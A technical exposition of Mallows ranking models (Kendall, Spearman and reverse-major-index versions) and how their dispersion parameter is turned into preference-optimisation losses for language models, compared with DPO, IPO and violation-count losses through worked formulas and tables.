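For items further apart, Chen and colleagues give the formula that Mallows derived. If the items are s places apart in the central ranking, the higher one stays ahead with probability

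(s + 1) / (1 − φ^(s+1)) − s / (1 − φ^s)

At φ = 0.5, the probability that a sampled ranking puts two items in the same order as the central ranking is 0.667 for items next to each other in the central ranking, 0.762 for items two places apart, 0.838 for three, 0.934 for five and 0.996 for ten.

These probabilities do not depend on how many other items are in the list. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) explain why in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, by generating a ranking one item at a time. The procedure starts with A and puts B below it with probability 1/(1 + φ), and otherwise above. It then puts C at the bottom, in the middle or at the top, with probabilities in the proportion 1 : φ : φ². Inserting a new item never changes the order of those already placed. The procedure also shows why Z is easy to compute in the Kendall version, where it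 is the product (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) and so on, with one factor for each item after the first. For three items at φ = 0.5, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. The Spearman version has no such formula. According to *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017), researchers can compute its Z exactly only for moderate numbers of items and must otherwise approximate it, so they have studied that version less.

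In the reverse-major-index version, every pair keeps its central order with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart the items are. You can check this in the table of three items, where A is above B, B above C and A above C with a probability of 0.667 each. It is a special case of the result for which Feng and Tang developed the distance. When people choose their favourite from any set of M items, the one that ranks i-th within that set gets a share of

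φ^(i−1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(M−1))

At φ = 0.5, the shares for three items are 57%, 29% and 14%. The Kendall version gives the same shares when all the items are available, but not when people choose from a subset, and computing those subset probabilities requires a much more complicated algorithm.

### Positions instead of scores

Suppose a central ranking contains nine responses, and people prefer each one to the next at odds of 2 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce, the odds for each step multiply, so the odds of preferring the first response to the last are 256 to 1. In the Kendall version of the Mallows model, they are about 72 to 1. In the reverse-major-index version, they are 2 to 1, the same as for neighbouring responses.

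Unlike those under Plackett-Luce, the choice probabilities also don't satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. When people choose from A, B and C at φ = 0.5, A gets four times as many first choices as C in both the Kendall and reverse-major-index versions. Without B, the ratio falls to 3.2 and 2 respectively. Near-duplicates are still a problem in both versions. The central favourite always has the largest share of first choices, so if near-duplicates split the majority's first choices, a less popular type of answer can still top the central ranking.

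Plackett-Luce is also more flexible because the score gap can differ between each pair of neighbouring responses, whereas a Mallows model has one φ for the whole ranking. For example, Plackett-Luce scores of 5, 0.1 and 0 give 98.6% agreement on the best response but an almost even split over the order of the other two. To match the 98.6%, the Kendall version of the Mallows model needs a φ of about 0.014, which also means 98.6% agreement on the order of the other two. An extension by Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci, which Marden describes, removes this restriction by giving each stage of the ranking its own parameter. The language-model methods of Chen and colleagues and of Tang and Feng use a single φ for each prompt.

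Feng and Tang tested their reverse-major-index version of the Mallows model on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They fitted this version, a Kendall version and Plackett-Luce to the first choices of 4,000 people from a few menus, then predicted what the other 1,000 would choose from other menus. The reverse-major-index version predicted best. However, its advantage over the Kendall version is weak evidence that its distance fits people better, because they fitted the Kendall version with a heuristic that they prove can miss the true parameters even with unlimited data.

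### The same φ in lists of different lengths

The same φ can correspond to different amounts of agreement. The figures below are for the Kendall version at φ = 0.5. Rankings drawn uniformly at random would reverse half of all pairs on average.

| Items | Pairs reversed, on average | Central favourite comes first | Exact central ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 30% | 57% | 38% |
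| 4 | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| 9 | 17% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 7% | 50% | 0.00001% |

The share of reversed pairs falls because a longer list contains more pairs that are far apart in the central ranking, which people seldom reverse. Boehmer and colleagues did not find this pattern in rankings of American college football teams, Spotify songs and Tour de France cyclists. Disagreement, measured on a scale from identical to maximally varied rankings, stayed about the same however long the list was, so the fitted φ has to rise with length. For Spotify, it was around 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 with 160, though nothing suggests that listeners' tastes were more varied in the longer lists.

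They propose a normalised parameter, the expected number of reversed pairs divided by the expected number in random rankings. At φ = 0.5 it is 0.60 for three items and 0.35 for nine. To show why normalising matters, they describe a company that asks people to rank 5 conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones, and estimates φ at 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The company might conclude that opinions on the provocative ones vary far more. By the formula for expected distance, the shares of reversed pairs are 25% and 35%. Opinions on the provocative ones do vary more, but a φ of just under 0.7 would produce the same 35% in a list of five. Language-model data have the same problem when list lengths vary. In OpenAI's lists of four to nine responses, a φ of 0.5 would mean that labelers reverse 27% of pairs in the shortest lists and 17% in the longest.

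The Spearman version is even more sensitive to length. Chen and colleagues consider swapping the best of three items with the second, which gives a Spearman distance of 2. Adding 97 other items between those two raises the distance for the same swap to 2 × 98², or 19,208. The Kendall distance would be 195.

### Dispersion and concentration

Many statisticians write the model in the equivalent form exp(−θd) instead of φ^d, where θ = −log φ. As φ increases, θ decreases, from large values when people agree to 0 when rankings are random. A φ of 0.1 corresponds to a θ of 2.30, 0.5 to 0.69 and 0.9 to 0.11. *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019) describes θ as measuring concentration, which is the clearer name.

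Usage varies, though. Li, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Minimizing Time-to-Rank*, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) use φ and "dispersion" in the sense given here. Hamilton and colleagues write φ for the concentration. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) also writes φ for the concentration but calls it "dispersion". A reported dispersion of 0.1 can therefore mean that rankings are nearly unanimous or, if it is a concentration, nearly random, since exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. "Mallows' φ model" means the Kendall version and "Mallows' θ model" the Spearman version, whichever symbol is used for the parameter.

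### Variation and its causes

The parameter φ measures how much rankings vary, and rankings can vary without any difference of opinion. Boehmer and colleagues introduce it with the example of athletes who meet in a series of contests. A φ near 0 means the athletes differ greatly in strength, and a φ near 1 means they are so evenly matched that even the weakest sometimes wins. Similarly, a high φ in rankings of responses could mean that the responses are about equally good.

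For a single pair, φ contains no more information than the Bradley-Terry score difference. If 60 of 100 labels favour one response, the Kendall version with two items gives φ = 40/60 ≈ 0.67, whatever the reason for the split. If the two responses belong to a longer central ranking, one pair isn't enough to determine φ. A 76% preference gives φ ≈ 0.31 if the responses are adjacent in that ranking, but φ = 0.5 if they are two places apart.

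Full rankings from many people would be enough to estimate φ, but a handful may not be. *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025), a study of how diseases progress, had only two to four partial rankings to combine. Standard Mallows software produced very different central rankings between runs, so the researchers took the central ranking from a Bradley-Terry fit and set the concentration by hand.

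A single Mallows model also assumes that rankings scatter around one consensus. Feng and Tang recommend their model for populations with an approximate consensus, and mixtures of several such models for other populations. In the extreme case, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The average Kendall distance from any central ranking is then 1.5, the same as if everyone ranked at random, so the best-fitting φ is 1 in both cases.

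## How is a Mallows model turned into a loss for a language model?

Fitting a Mallows model normally means finding the central ranking and then φ, which is easy with a handful of items. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits a Kendall version to 15,000 rankings of five language models by trying all 120 possible orders, keeping the most likely one, and then finding the best φ with a one-dimensional search. Refits on 1,000 resampled datasets all gave the same central ranking.

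Ten items already have 3.6 million possible orders. For longer lists, Feng and Tang turn the search for the central ranking into an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for the order of each pair and constraints that rule out cycles. With 100 kinds of sushi, a solver came within 2% of the optimum in about four minutes. The search is harder for language models because the central ranking has to cover responses that nobody has compared, or even written yet. Chen and colleagues avoid the search by using the policy to represent the ranking.

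### Replacing ranks with log-ratios

Write μ(y|x) for the position of a response in the central ranking for a prompt, with 1 for the best. Chen and colleagues set the reward equal to −μ(y|x), so that a better rank means a higher reward, and keep the usual KL penalty. The algebra behind DPO then applies without change and gives

−μ(y|x) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The normaliser cancels when one response is compared with another, which leaves

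μ(y_l|x) − μ(y_w|x) = βΔ

The difference in rank between two responses is therefore βΔ, where Δ is their log-ratio gap. Any pairwise formula that depends only on this difference becomes a loss once βΔ replaces it. Tang and Feng make the same substitution.

The identity is exact only for the optimal policy, which would be an odd one. Neighbours in the ranking differ by 1, so at β = 0.1 the log-ratio gap between them is 10, and each step up the ranking multiplies a response's probability, relative to the reference policy, by about 22,000. If the ranking covered every possible text, nearly all the probability would fall on the first few dozen responses, even if the reference policy gave the best one a log-probability as low as −310. Training doesn't impose these gaps, and βΔ can take any real value, such as the 0.7 in the necklace example, which would put the short answer seven tenths of a place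 above the long one.

### The Spearman loss

For the Spearman version, Chen and colleagues use the pair formula

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(c(x) × (μ(y₂|x) − μ(y₁|x))), where c(x) = −2 log φ(x)

The dispersion factor c(x) is large when people agree and close to zero when rankings are nearly random. Multiplying this formula over all the pairs in a ranking of n items shows how it relates to the Spearman distance. Each pair contributes exp(−c × rank of the winner), divided by a sum that is the same whichever item wins. The item in place i wins n − i comparisons, so the product is proportional to exp(c × Σᵢ i × μᵢ), where μᵢ is the central rank of that item. The Spearman distance is the sum of the squared differences (i − μᵢ)², which equals a constant minus 2 Σᵢ i × μᵢ. The product is therefore proportional to exp(−(c/2) × Spearman distance), which is φ raised to the Spearman distance.

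The pair formula is thus only one component of the ranking model, so at φ = 0.5 it gives a probability of 0.800 for neighbours, while the probability in finished rankings of three is 0.824. In finished rankings of four, the probability is 0.823 for the top two or the bottom two and 0.846 for the middle two. The formula is exact when there are only two responses. The mismatch is small, and it hardly matters for data from annotators who see two responses at a time, because the formula describes a single comparison.

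Substituting βΔ for the difference in rank gives the loss:

loss = −log σ(c(x) × βΔ)

This is the DPO loss with the margin multiplied by c(x). The two losses are identical when c(x) = 1, which means φ ≈ 0.61. For the necklace pair, with βΔ = 0.7, the loss depends on φ as follows.

| φ | c(x) | Predicted preference for the short answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 54% | 0.62 |
| 0.61 (DPO) | 1 | 67% | 0.40 |
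| 0.5 | 1.39 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 4.61 | 96% | 0.04 |

In effect, each prompt has its own β.

### The Kendall loss and its jump at zero

The Kendall version needs no such compromise over pairs, because Mallows derived the exact probability that an item stays ahead of another s places below it. Chen and colleagues put βΔ in place of s:

loss = −log h(βΔ), where h(s) = (s + 1) / (1 − φ^(s+1)) − s / (1 − φ^s) for s > 0, and h(−s) = 1 − h(s)

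However, Mallows derived the formula for whole numbers. Two different responses are always at least one place apart, so the ranking model does not cover values of s between −1 and 1. Training starts in the middle of that range. As s falls to zero, h(s) approaches 1/(1 − φ) + 1/log φ instead of one half. At φ = 0.5 this limit is 0.557, and the limit from below is 0.443, so the predicted preference jumps by 11 percentage points when two responses swap order. At φ = 0.05, which Chen and colleagues use in a small simulation, it jumps from 0.28 to 0.72.

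The formula divides zero by zero when a pair's gap is exactly zero. Every pair has a gap of zero at the start of training, so the loss is undefined at that point.

Chen and colleagues offer two smooth replacements for the Kendall curve. One is a cubic polynomial used only in a band around zero. The band extends either 0.1 or c(x) on each side, and c(x) is about 1.4 at φ = 0.5. The simpler replacement is a sigmoid, σ(−s log φ), which applies everywhere and matches the exact formula at s = 1, where both equal 1/(1 + φ). The table compares the predicted preferences at φ = 0.5.

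| βΔ | DPO | Spearman | Kendall, exact formula | Kendall, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 53% | 57% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 93% | 97% |

The sigmoid exaggerates agreement about responses that are several places apart. It also removes the difference between the two Mallows versions, since σ(−s log φ) is the Spearman formula without the factor of 2. As Chen and colleagues point out, the Kendall loss at β = 0.2 is then exactly the Spearman loss at β = 0.1. Developers have to tune β anyway, so the two versions are the same method.

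### Counting order violations

Tang and Feng start from the reverse-major-index version and call their general method Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. In that version, if v of the M available responses are above the chosen one in the central ranking, the probability of the choice is

φ^v / (1 + φ + … + φ^(M−1))

The negative logarithm of the Mallows probability is v × (−log φ(x)) plus the logarithm of the denominator. Tang and Feng drop the denominator because it doesn't depend on the central ranking, and therefore not on the policy. When log-ratios replace ranks, v becomes the number of order violations, meaning responses whose implicit reward is higher than that of the chosen one. The loss is this number multiplied by −log φ(x).

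For a single pair of responses, the loss is −log φ if the implicit rewards put them in the wrong order and zero if the order is right. Suppose five responses have implicit rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.6, and an annotator picks the third as the best. Two responses have higher rewards than the annotator's choice, so at φ = 0.5 the loss is −2 log 0.5 ≈ 1.39.

When annotators rank only their k favourites out of M responses, the count adds M − i for each place i from 1 to k − 1 where the response in place i + 1 has a higher implicit reward than the one in place i. It then adds 1 for every unranked response with a higher implicit reward than the one in place k. With five responses and two favourites, the count adds 4 if the second favourite has a higher implicit reward than the first, and 1 for each unranked response with a higher implicit reward than the second favourite. These weights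 come from the reverse major index.

Up to this point, the loss matches the ranking model. With a constant φ, it is the same count that Feng and Tang minimise with their integer program, and a policy cannot produce cycles because each response has only one implicit reward. However, multiplying every implicit reward by a positive number does not change their order, so β has no effect on the count and the KL penalty from the start of the derivation has dropped out.

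The count is also flat except where two responses change places, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Tang and Feng therefore replace each violation, which is 0 or 1, with a sigmoid. As in the Plackett-Luce loss, gᵢ is the implicit reward of the response in place i. Here gⱼ is the implicit reward of a response the annotator didn't choose.

| Feedback | Loss, as a multiple of −log φ(x) |
|---|---|
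| Pair | σ(−βΔ) |
| Single best of M | Σⱼ σ(gⱼ − g₁) |
| Top k of M | Σᵢ (M − i) σ(gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ), for i from 1 to k − 1, + Σⱼ σ(gⱼ − g_k) |

With the sigmoid, β matters again, but it now controls how sharp the step is. In the necklace example the policy has the order right, with a log-ratio gap of 7. At β = 0.1 the pair still counts as 0.33 of a violation, and at β = 1 it would count as 0.001. Tang and Feng present this as a benefit, because the loss now rewards a policy for ranking responses correctly by a clear margin. This also departs from the ranking model, in which only the order matters.

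### Split labels and the missing normaliser

Smoothing also undermines the earlier step of dropping the denominator. For a pair, the exponents of φ were originally 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other, so the denominator was always 1 + φ and could be dropped. After smoothing, the exponents are σ(−βΔ) and σ(βΔ). For the probabilities to add up to one, the denominator would have to change with the gap, from 2√φ at zero to 1 + φ when the gap is large. At φ = 0.5, it would go from 1.41 to 1.50. This small change determines what happens when people disagree.

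Suppose 60% of labels favour one response. The average smoothed loss is proportional to 0.6 × σ(−βΔ) + 0.4 × σ(βΔ), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2 × σ(−βΔ). This loss keeps falling as the gap Δ grows, so no finite gap minimises it. DPO's loss has its minimum at βΔ ≈ 0.41, where the predicted preference is 60%. The smoothed loss would also have a minimum if it kept its proper denominator, at βΔ ≈ 1.34 for φ = 0.5.

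This behaviour is well known in classification. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that, for the sigmoid loss in general, the best score goes to plus or minus infinity, depending only on which label is in the majority. The loss therefore recovers which of two responses is preferred, but not how strongly.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, treat this as a strength. They study losses for which the values at z and −z always add up to the same constant, and the sigmoid loss is one of these, with a constant of 1. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss becomes

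(1 − ε) × ℓ(z) + ε × ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) × ℓ(z) + ε

If ε is below one half, the noise shrinks and shifts the loss but does not move its minimum. Nishimori and colleagues extend this result to noise that favours one side. They also prove that a loss of this kind puts rewards in the right order, given enough data on every pair, and that this order is sufficient for the trained policy to earn a higher average reward than the reference policy.

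Their method applies such a loss to the DPO margin. With the sigmoid loss, the result is exactly Tang and Feng's pair loss with a constant φ, although the classification argument behind their method doesn't involve rankings. In a Mallows model, the 40% minority are people whose rankings lie further from the consensus, whereas in the classification argument their labels are errors.

Haldar and colleagues use a similar loss, also without a Mallows model. They train the policy to separate the distribution of preferred responses from that of rejected ones. When they measure the separation by total variation, a standard distance between distributions, the loss for a pair is half the difference σ(g of the rejected response) − σ(g of the preferred one). The sigmoid applies to each implicit reward separately, not to their difference.

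### Which pairs drive the updates?

All the pair losses raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. They differ in the weight of the update. For DPO the weight is β × σ(−βΔ), and for the Spearman loss it is c(x) × β × σ(−c(x)βΔ). For the smoothed violation count it is

−log φ(x) × β × σ(βΔ) × σ(−βΔ)

The extra factor σ(βΔ) changes the behaviour on pairs the policy puts in the wrong order. The table gives the weights at φ = 0.5, as multiples of β.

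| βΔ | DPO | Spearman | Violation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (badly wrong) | 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 0.07 |
| 0 (tied) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 5 (clearly right) | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

DPO and the Spearman loss give the most weight to the pairs that the policy misranks most badly. Tang and Feng's loss gives the most weight to nearly tied pairs, which they describe as the harder and more informative comparisons, and very little to badly misranked pairs. At βΔ = −5, DPO's weight is more than 200 times as large as theirs.

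Whether to ignore such pairs depends on how they arise. The gap measures change from the reference policy, so every pair starts at zero with full weight, even if the reference policy gives the rejected response a far higher probability. A pair can reach −5 only if updates from other pairs have outweighed its own. This may happen because the label is a mistake, in which case ignoring the pair is right. But the label may also be a correct exception to a common pattern. For example, if most annotators prefer detailed responses, the other pairs will push the model the wrong way on a prompt that needs a one-word answer. DPO would keep correcting the model on that pair, whereas the violation count would give the pair little weight.

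The forms for longer feedback have a peculiarity of their own at the start of training. Take five responses, of which an annotator has ranked the best two. All the gaps are zero, so every sigmoid has the same slope of 0.25. The comparison between the two favourites has a weight of 4, which pushes the best response up by 1 and the second-best down by 1. The three comparisons with unranked responses push the second-best up by 0.75 and each unranked response down by 0.25. In total, the best response goes up by 1 and each of the other four goes down by 0.25, including the one that the annotator put second. (These figures leave out the common factor of β × −log φ.)

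Those are the same pushes that the single-best loss gives. The same is true for any k, including a full ranking, because the weights M − i decrease by 1 from each place to the next. The order below first place has an effect only after gaps have opened between the responses. Under Plackett-Luce, that order affects the first update. With the same two favourites, this update pushes the best response up by 0.80 and the second-best up by 0.55, and pushes the other three down by 0.45 each.

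### What is left of the ranking model?

In a Mallows model, ranks are whole numbers and neighbours are exactly one place apart. This fixed spacing makes it possible to determine φ from preference data. If 80% of people prefer one response to its neighbour, the Spearman pair formula allows only φ = 0.5. Once the gap is βΔ, which can take any value, the same 80% is consistent with a gap of 1 at φ = 0.5, a gap of 0.5 at φ = 0.25, or a gap of 2 at φ ≈ 0.71. We cannot tell from the labels which combination is right, just as we could not determine a temperature from them in the Plackett-Luce model. The result is a Bradley-Terry model with a scale that someone has set separately for each prompt.

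It is also unclear which responses the central ranking should contain. If it contains every possible text, almost any two responses have a great many paraphrases and variants between them. In the Kendall version at φ = 0.5, people agree 99.6% of the time about responses ten places apart, so they would agree about nearly everything, far more than the 73% agreement among OpenAI's labelers. A φ extremely close to 1 could lower this agreement, but then c(x) would be close to zero for every prompt. If the ranking contains only the responses in the dataset, adding a response between two adjacent ones should widen the gap between them from one place to two. An implicit reward cannot reproduce that change because it doesn't depend on which other responses are in the list.

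Chen and colleagues' extensions suggest that the multiplier is the useful part. They also apply it to IPO, a pairwise method that fits the gap to a fixed target, and to SimPO, which has no reference policy. Neither loss comes from a Mallows model, and the multiplier can be applied to both without one.

Tang and Feng's loss keeps more of the Mallows model, including the weights that the reverse major index gives to each position. The model does not depend on how far apart two responses are, and the loss barely does when the gap is large, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. φ is a multiplier in this loss too, but it multiplies the loss itself instead of the term inside the sigmoid.

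The preference labels cannot be used to set φ here either, because a count of violations multiplied by −log φ is smallest when φ = 1, where the loss is zero whatever the policy does. Feng and Tang could estimate φ from their sushi data because they kept the denominator, which penalises values close to 1. If 30% of pairs violate the central ranking, for example, the estimate is φ = 3/7, or about 0.43. Without the denominator, both language-model methods instead take φ from the model's uncertainty about the next token.

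## What does the dispersion parameter change in the fine-tuned model?

Chen and colleagues put φ inside the sigmoid, through the dispersion factor c(x) = −2 log φ(x), while Tang and Feng multiply the whole loss by −log φ(x). The difference hardly matters for the first update, because both methods weight each prompt in proportion to −log φ(x). But only the multiplier inside the sigmoid changes how large a log-ratio gap the policy would eventually reach.

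### A faster start and a smaller final gap

Suppose a share p of the labels on a pair favours one response. The average Spearman loss is smallest when the predicted preference equals p, which gives

optimal Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) / (c(x) × β)

With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the optimal gap is 27.7 for a dispersion factor of 0.5, 13.9 for a factor of 1 (ordinary DPO) and 6.9 for a factor of 2. Since a larger factor stands for more agreement, the policy separates the two responses less, for the same labels, on prompts where people supposedly agree more.

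At the start of training, the order is reversed. On average, a label pushes the gap by c(x) × β × (p − σ(c(x)βΔ)). The table shows this push in multiples of β, again for an 80% majority and β = 0.1.

| Gap so far | c = 0.5 (φ ≈ 0.78) | c = 1 (φ ≈ 0.61) | c = 2 (φ ≈ 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| 20 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.36 |

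A negative number means that the labels shrink the gap. With a factor of 2, the labels at first widen the gap four times as strongly as with a factor of 0.5, but they begin to shrink it before it reaches 10. Chen and colleagues write that low dispersion gives preference pairs "more weight", which describes the first row of the table well but not the last.

### A stronger penalty where people agree

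Chen and colleagues show that the Spearman loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of βc(x) instead of β. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is therefore highest on questions like 1 + 1 and lowest on questions like the best American city to live in. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of giving more weight to prompts whose answers people agree on.

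The same proposition has an equivalent version in which the penalty stays at β and the reward changes. In the text, c(x) weights the reward, but the formula and the proof divide the reward by c(x). The formula is correct, because dividing the reward by c(x) has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty by c(x). The confusion may come from the paper's introduction, where the reward is a dispersion term multiplied by a scaled reward, which is the negative rank in the Mallows model. Training with a penalty of βc(x) removes that dispersion term.

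### What a correct φ would do

Suppose the Spearman pair formula describes people exactly and the developers know the true φ. If two responses are s places apart in the central ranking, the log-odds of preferring the higher one are c(x) × s. Putting these log-odds into the formula for the optimal gap gives

optimal Δ = (c(x) × s) / (c(x) × β) = s / β

The dispersion factor cancels under the Spearman loss, so with β = 0.1 the optimal gap between neighbours in the ranking is 10 at every value of φ. This gap multiplies the odds of the better response by 22,000 relative to the reference policy. At φ = 0.5, 80% of people prefer the better of two neighbours, and DPO would produce a gap of 13.9, which multiplies the odds by about a million. At φ = 0.9, only 55% do, and DPO would produce a gap of 2.1, which multiplies the odds by about 8.

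If β = 1 and the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, a policy trained with DPO would match the annotators' split, producing the better response 80% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. A policy trained with the Spearman loss would produce it 73% of the time in both. With a correct dispersion factor, the policy therefore depends only on rank, not on how much the annotators disagree.

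In this calculation, only DPO's policy varies with the level of agreement, although Chen and colleagues object that DPO ignores differences in agreement. Whether removing that variation is an improvement depends on why people disagree. If everyone shares one ranking and makes mistakes in reporting it, as the Mallows model would allow, a developer wants the rank, and DPO learns too little from pairs that are hard to judge. If people want different things, the Spearman loss turns a 55% majority into near certainty. At β = 0.1 and with equal starting probabilities, the trained policy would give the less popular response about once in 22,000 attempts, compared with about once in nine under DPO.

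An inaccurate φ corrects for too little or too much of the disagreement. The optimal gap is then s/β times the ratio of the true dispersion factor to the estimated one. The estimates may vary too little for this to matter much. For IMDB film reviews, almost all of Chen and colleagues' estimates of the multiplier lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Across that range, the optimal gap for an 80% majority at β = 0.1 falls from 17.3 to 11.6. Developers change the gap far more when they tune β. Chen and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.1 on a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

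### One label per pair

These optimal gaps are finite only because the labels on a pair conflict, but most pairs have a single label. A single label has the same effect as a unanimous vote. The best policy gives the rejected response zero probability however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based an objection to DPO on this problem, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) restates it. A dispersion factor does not help, because an infinite gap divided by c(x) is still infinite.

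In a small simulation by Chen and colleagues, for example, a policy chooses among five options and learns from 16 comparisons, in which one option loses all nine of its contests. The DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of that option approaches zero. The other four options have beaten one another often enough for their estimates to stay finite. The losing option really is worse, with an average reward of about 1 when the others average at least 15. But the DPO loss would push an option's probability towards zero in the same way if it had lost its only comparison by chance.

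*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) analyses the more realistic case in which training stops after a finite number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. The table shows the effect of c(x) during such a run for a single pair with one label, assuming gradient descent acts directly on the log-ratio gap. Each row gives the gaps after equal amounts of training, at β = 0.1.

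| Length of training | c = 0.5 | c = 1 (DPO) | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Longer | 16.4 | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| Very long | 71 | 50 | 32 |

In a short run, the prompt with the smallest dispersion factor has the smallest gap, so in practice the Spearman loss makes the model learn less from disputed prompts. At the optimum, a correct φ has the opposite effect and raises the gap on a 55% preference from 2.1 to 10.

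The early phase lasts longer when β is smaller. With a factor of 2, the gap stays larger than DPO's until both reach about 14 at β = 0.1, or about 137 at β = 0.01. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both DPO and the Spearman loss worked best at β = 0.01, so DPO's gap may never have become the larger one in that experiment.

The calculation omits the fact that a network cannot adjust one pair without affecting others. If annotators prefer short answers on some prompts and long ones on similar prompts, their labels may affect the network like conflicting labels on a single pair. The optimum can then be finite even though no pair has two labels, and training may get close enough to it for the stronger penalty to matter. A real run may therefore fall between the early phase and the optimum, and neither describes it completely.

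### A weight outside the loss

Tang and Feng's multiplier cannot change the optimum for any single prompt, because multiplying a loss by a positive number does not move its minimum. It only changes how much each prompt counts in training relative to the others. A prompt with φ = 0.5 has a weight of 0.69 and one with φ = 0.9 has a weight of 0.11, so the first counts 6.6 times as much as the second.

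The weights affect the finished model when the network cannot satisfy the preferences on every prompt. Suppose it cannot distinguish between six prompts and has to favour either short or long answers on all of them. Five prompts with φ = 0.9 favour long answers, and one with φ = 0.5 favours short ones. Long answers would win by five to one without the weights, but the weights make the single prompt outweigh the other five by 0.69 to 0.53. A network with enough capacity to treat each prompt separately would have the same optimum either way, and the weights would only change how quickly training reached it.

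The weight also cannot give the smoothed count of order violations a finite optimum. The lack of one for a 60% majority was not a special case. For any majority share p above one half and any φ between 0 and 1, the average loss is

−log φ(x) × [(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × σ(−βΔ)]

The first term in the brackets is constant. In the second, 2p − 1 is positive and σ(−βΔ) falls as the gap grows. A larger gap therefore always lowers the loss, which approaches −log φ(x) × (1 − p) but never reaches it. In the limit, the ratio of the minority response's probability to the majority response's is zero.

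Disagreement still affects the speed of training. The gap grows at a rate proportional to 2p − 1, so a pair with a 51% majority takes 50 times as long as a unanimous pair to reach any given gap, if the two have the same weight. A correct φ would slow training on the 51% pair much further. In the reverse-major-index version, an 80% preference corresponds to φ = 0.25 and a 51% preference to φ ≈ 0.96. With both effects combined, the gap for the 80% pair initially grows about a thousand times as fast as the gap for the 51% pair. A nearly even pair would then have little influence in a run of normal length, although the loss has no optimum that would preserve the near-even split.

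Tang and Feng's experiments do not test this, because they use a single reward model to rank all the responses. The model gives each response one score, so the labels for a pair never conflict.

### A limit on the gap

Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy for labels that never conflict. They start from a general objective, called ΨPO:

maximise: (average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′ | x))) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

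The response y comes from the policy in training and y′ from some other policy, while Ψ is any function that never decreases. DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which becomes infinite as p approaches 1. IPO, their alternative, uses Ψ(p) = p, which never exceeds 1. Its loss for one label is

loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, and the loss rises again if the gap exceeds 5. When labels conflict, the optimal gap is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares each loss's optimal gap at β = 0.1. The Spearman row applies when the two responses are neighbours in the central ranking and φ is correct.

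| Loss | 55% majority | 80% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 13.9 | 46.0 | no limit |
| Spearman | 10 | 10 | 10 | undefined |
| Smoothed violation count | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| IPO | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Of the four, only IPO has a finite optimum when the labels are unanimous, and its gap still depends on how much the labels disagree. Winata and colleagues report that in a synthetic experiment DPO was prone to overfitting, while IPO could avoid it.

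Chen and colleagues show that no single Ψ can reproduce their method, because the relation between reward and preference varies by prompt. They therefore generalise ΨPO by multiplying Ψ by a function of the prompt, f(x). The Spearman loss corresponds to DPO's Ψ with f(x) = 1/c(x), the same division by the dispersion factor as before. For the Kendall version, they combine f(x) = −1/log φ(x) with the inverse of the Kendall curve. That curve already contains φ, so the theorem appears to include dispersion twice, and f(x) should be 1 when the exact curve is used. Their f(x) would be right for the sigmoid they substitute for the curve, if Ψ is the same as in DPO.

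If c(x) multiplies the gap in their version of IPO as it does in the Spearman loss, the target for the gap becomes 1/(2βc(x)). At β = 0.1, c(x) = 2 would halve the target to 2.5 and c(x) = 0.5 would double it to 10, even with one label per pair. But at β = 0.005, the value in their IPO experiment, the target is 100 when c(x) = 1. Training may never reach a gap that large, and until it does, a larger c(x) again pushes the gap up more strongly.

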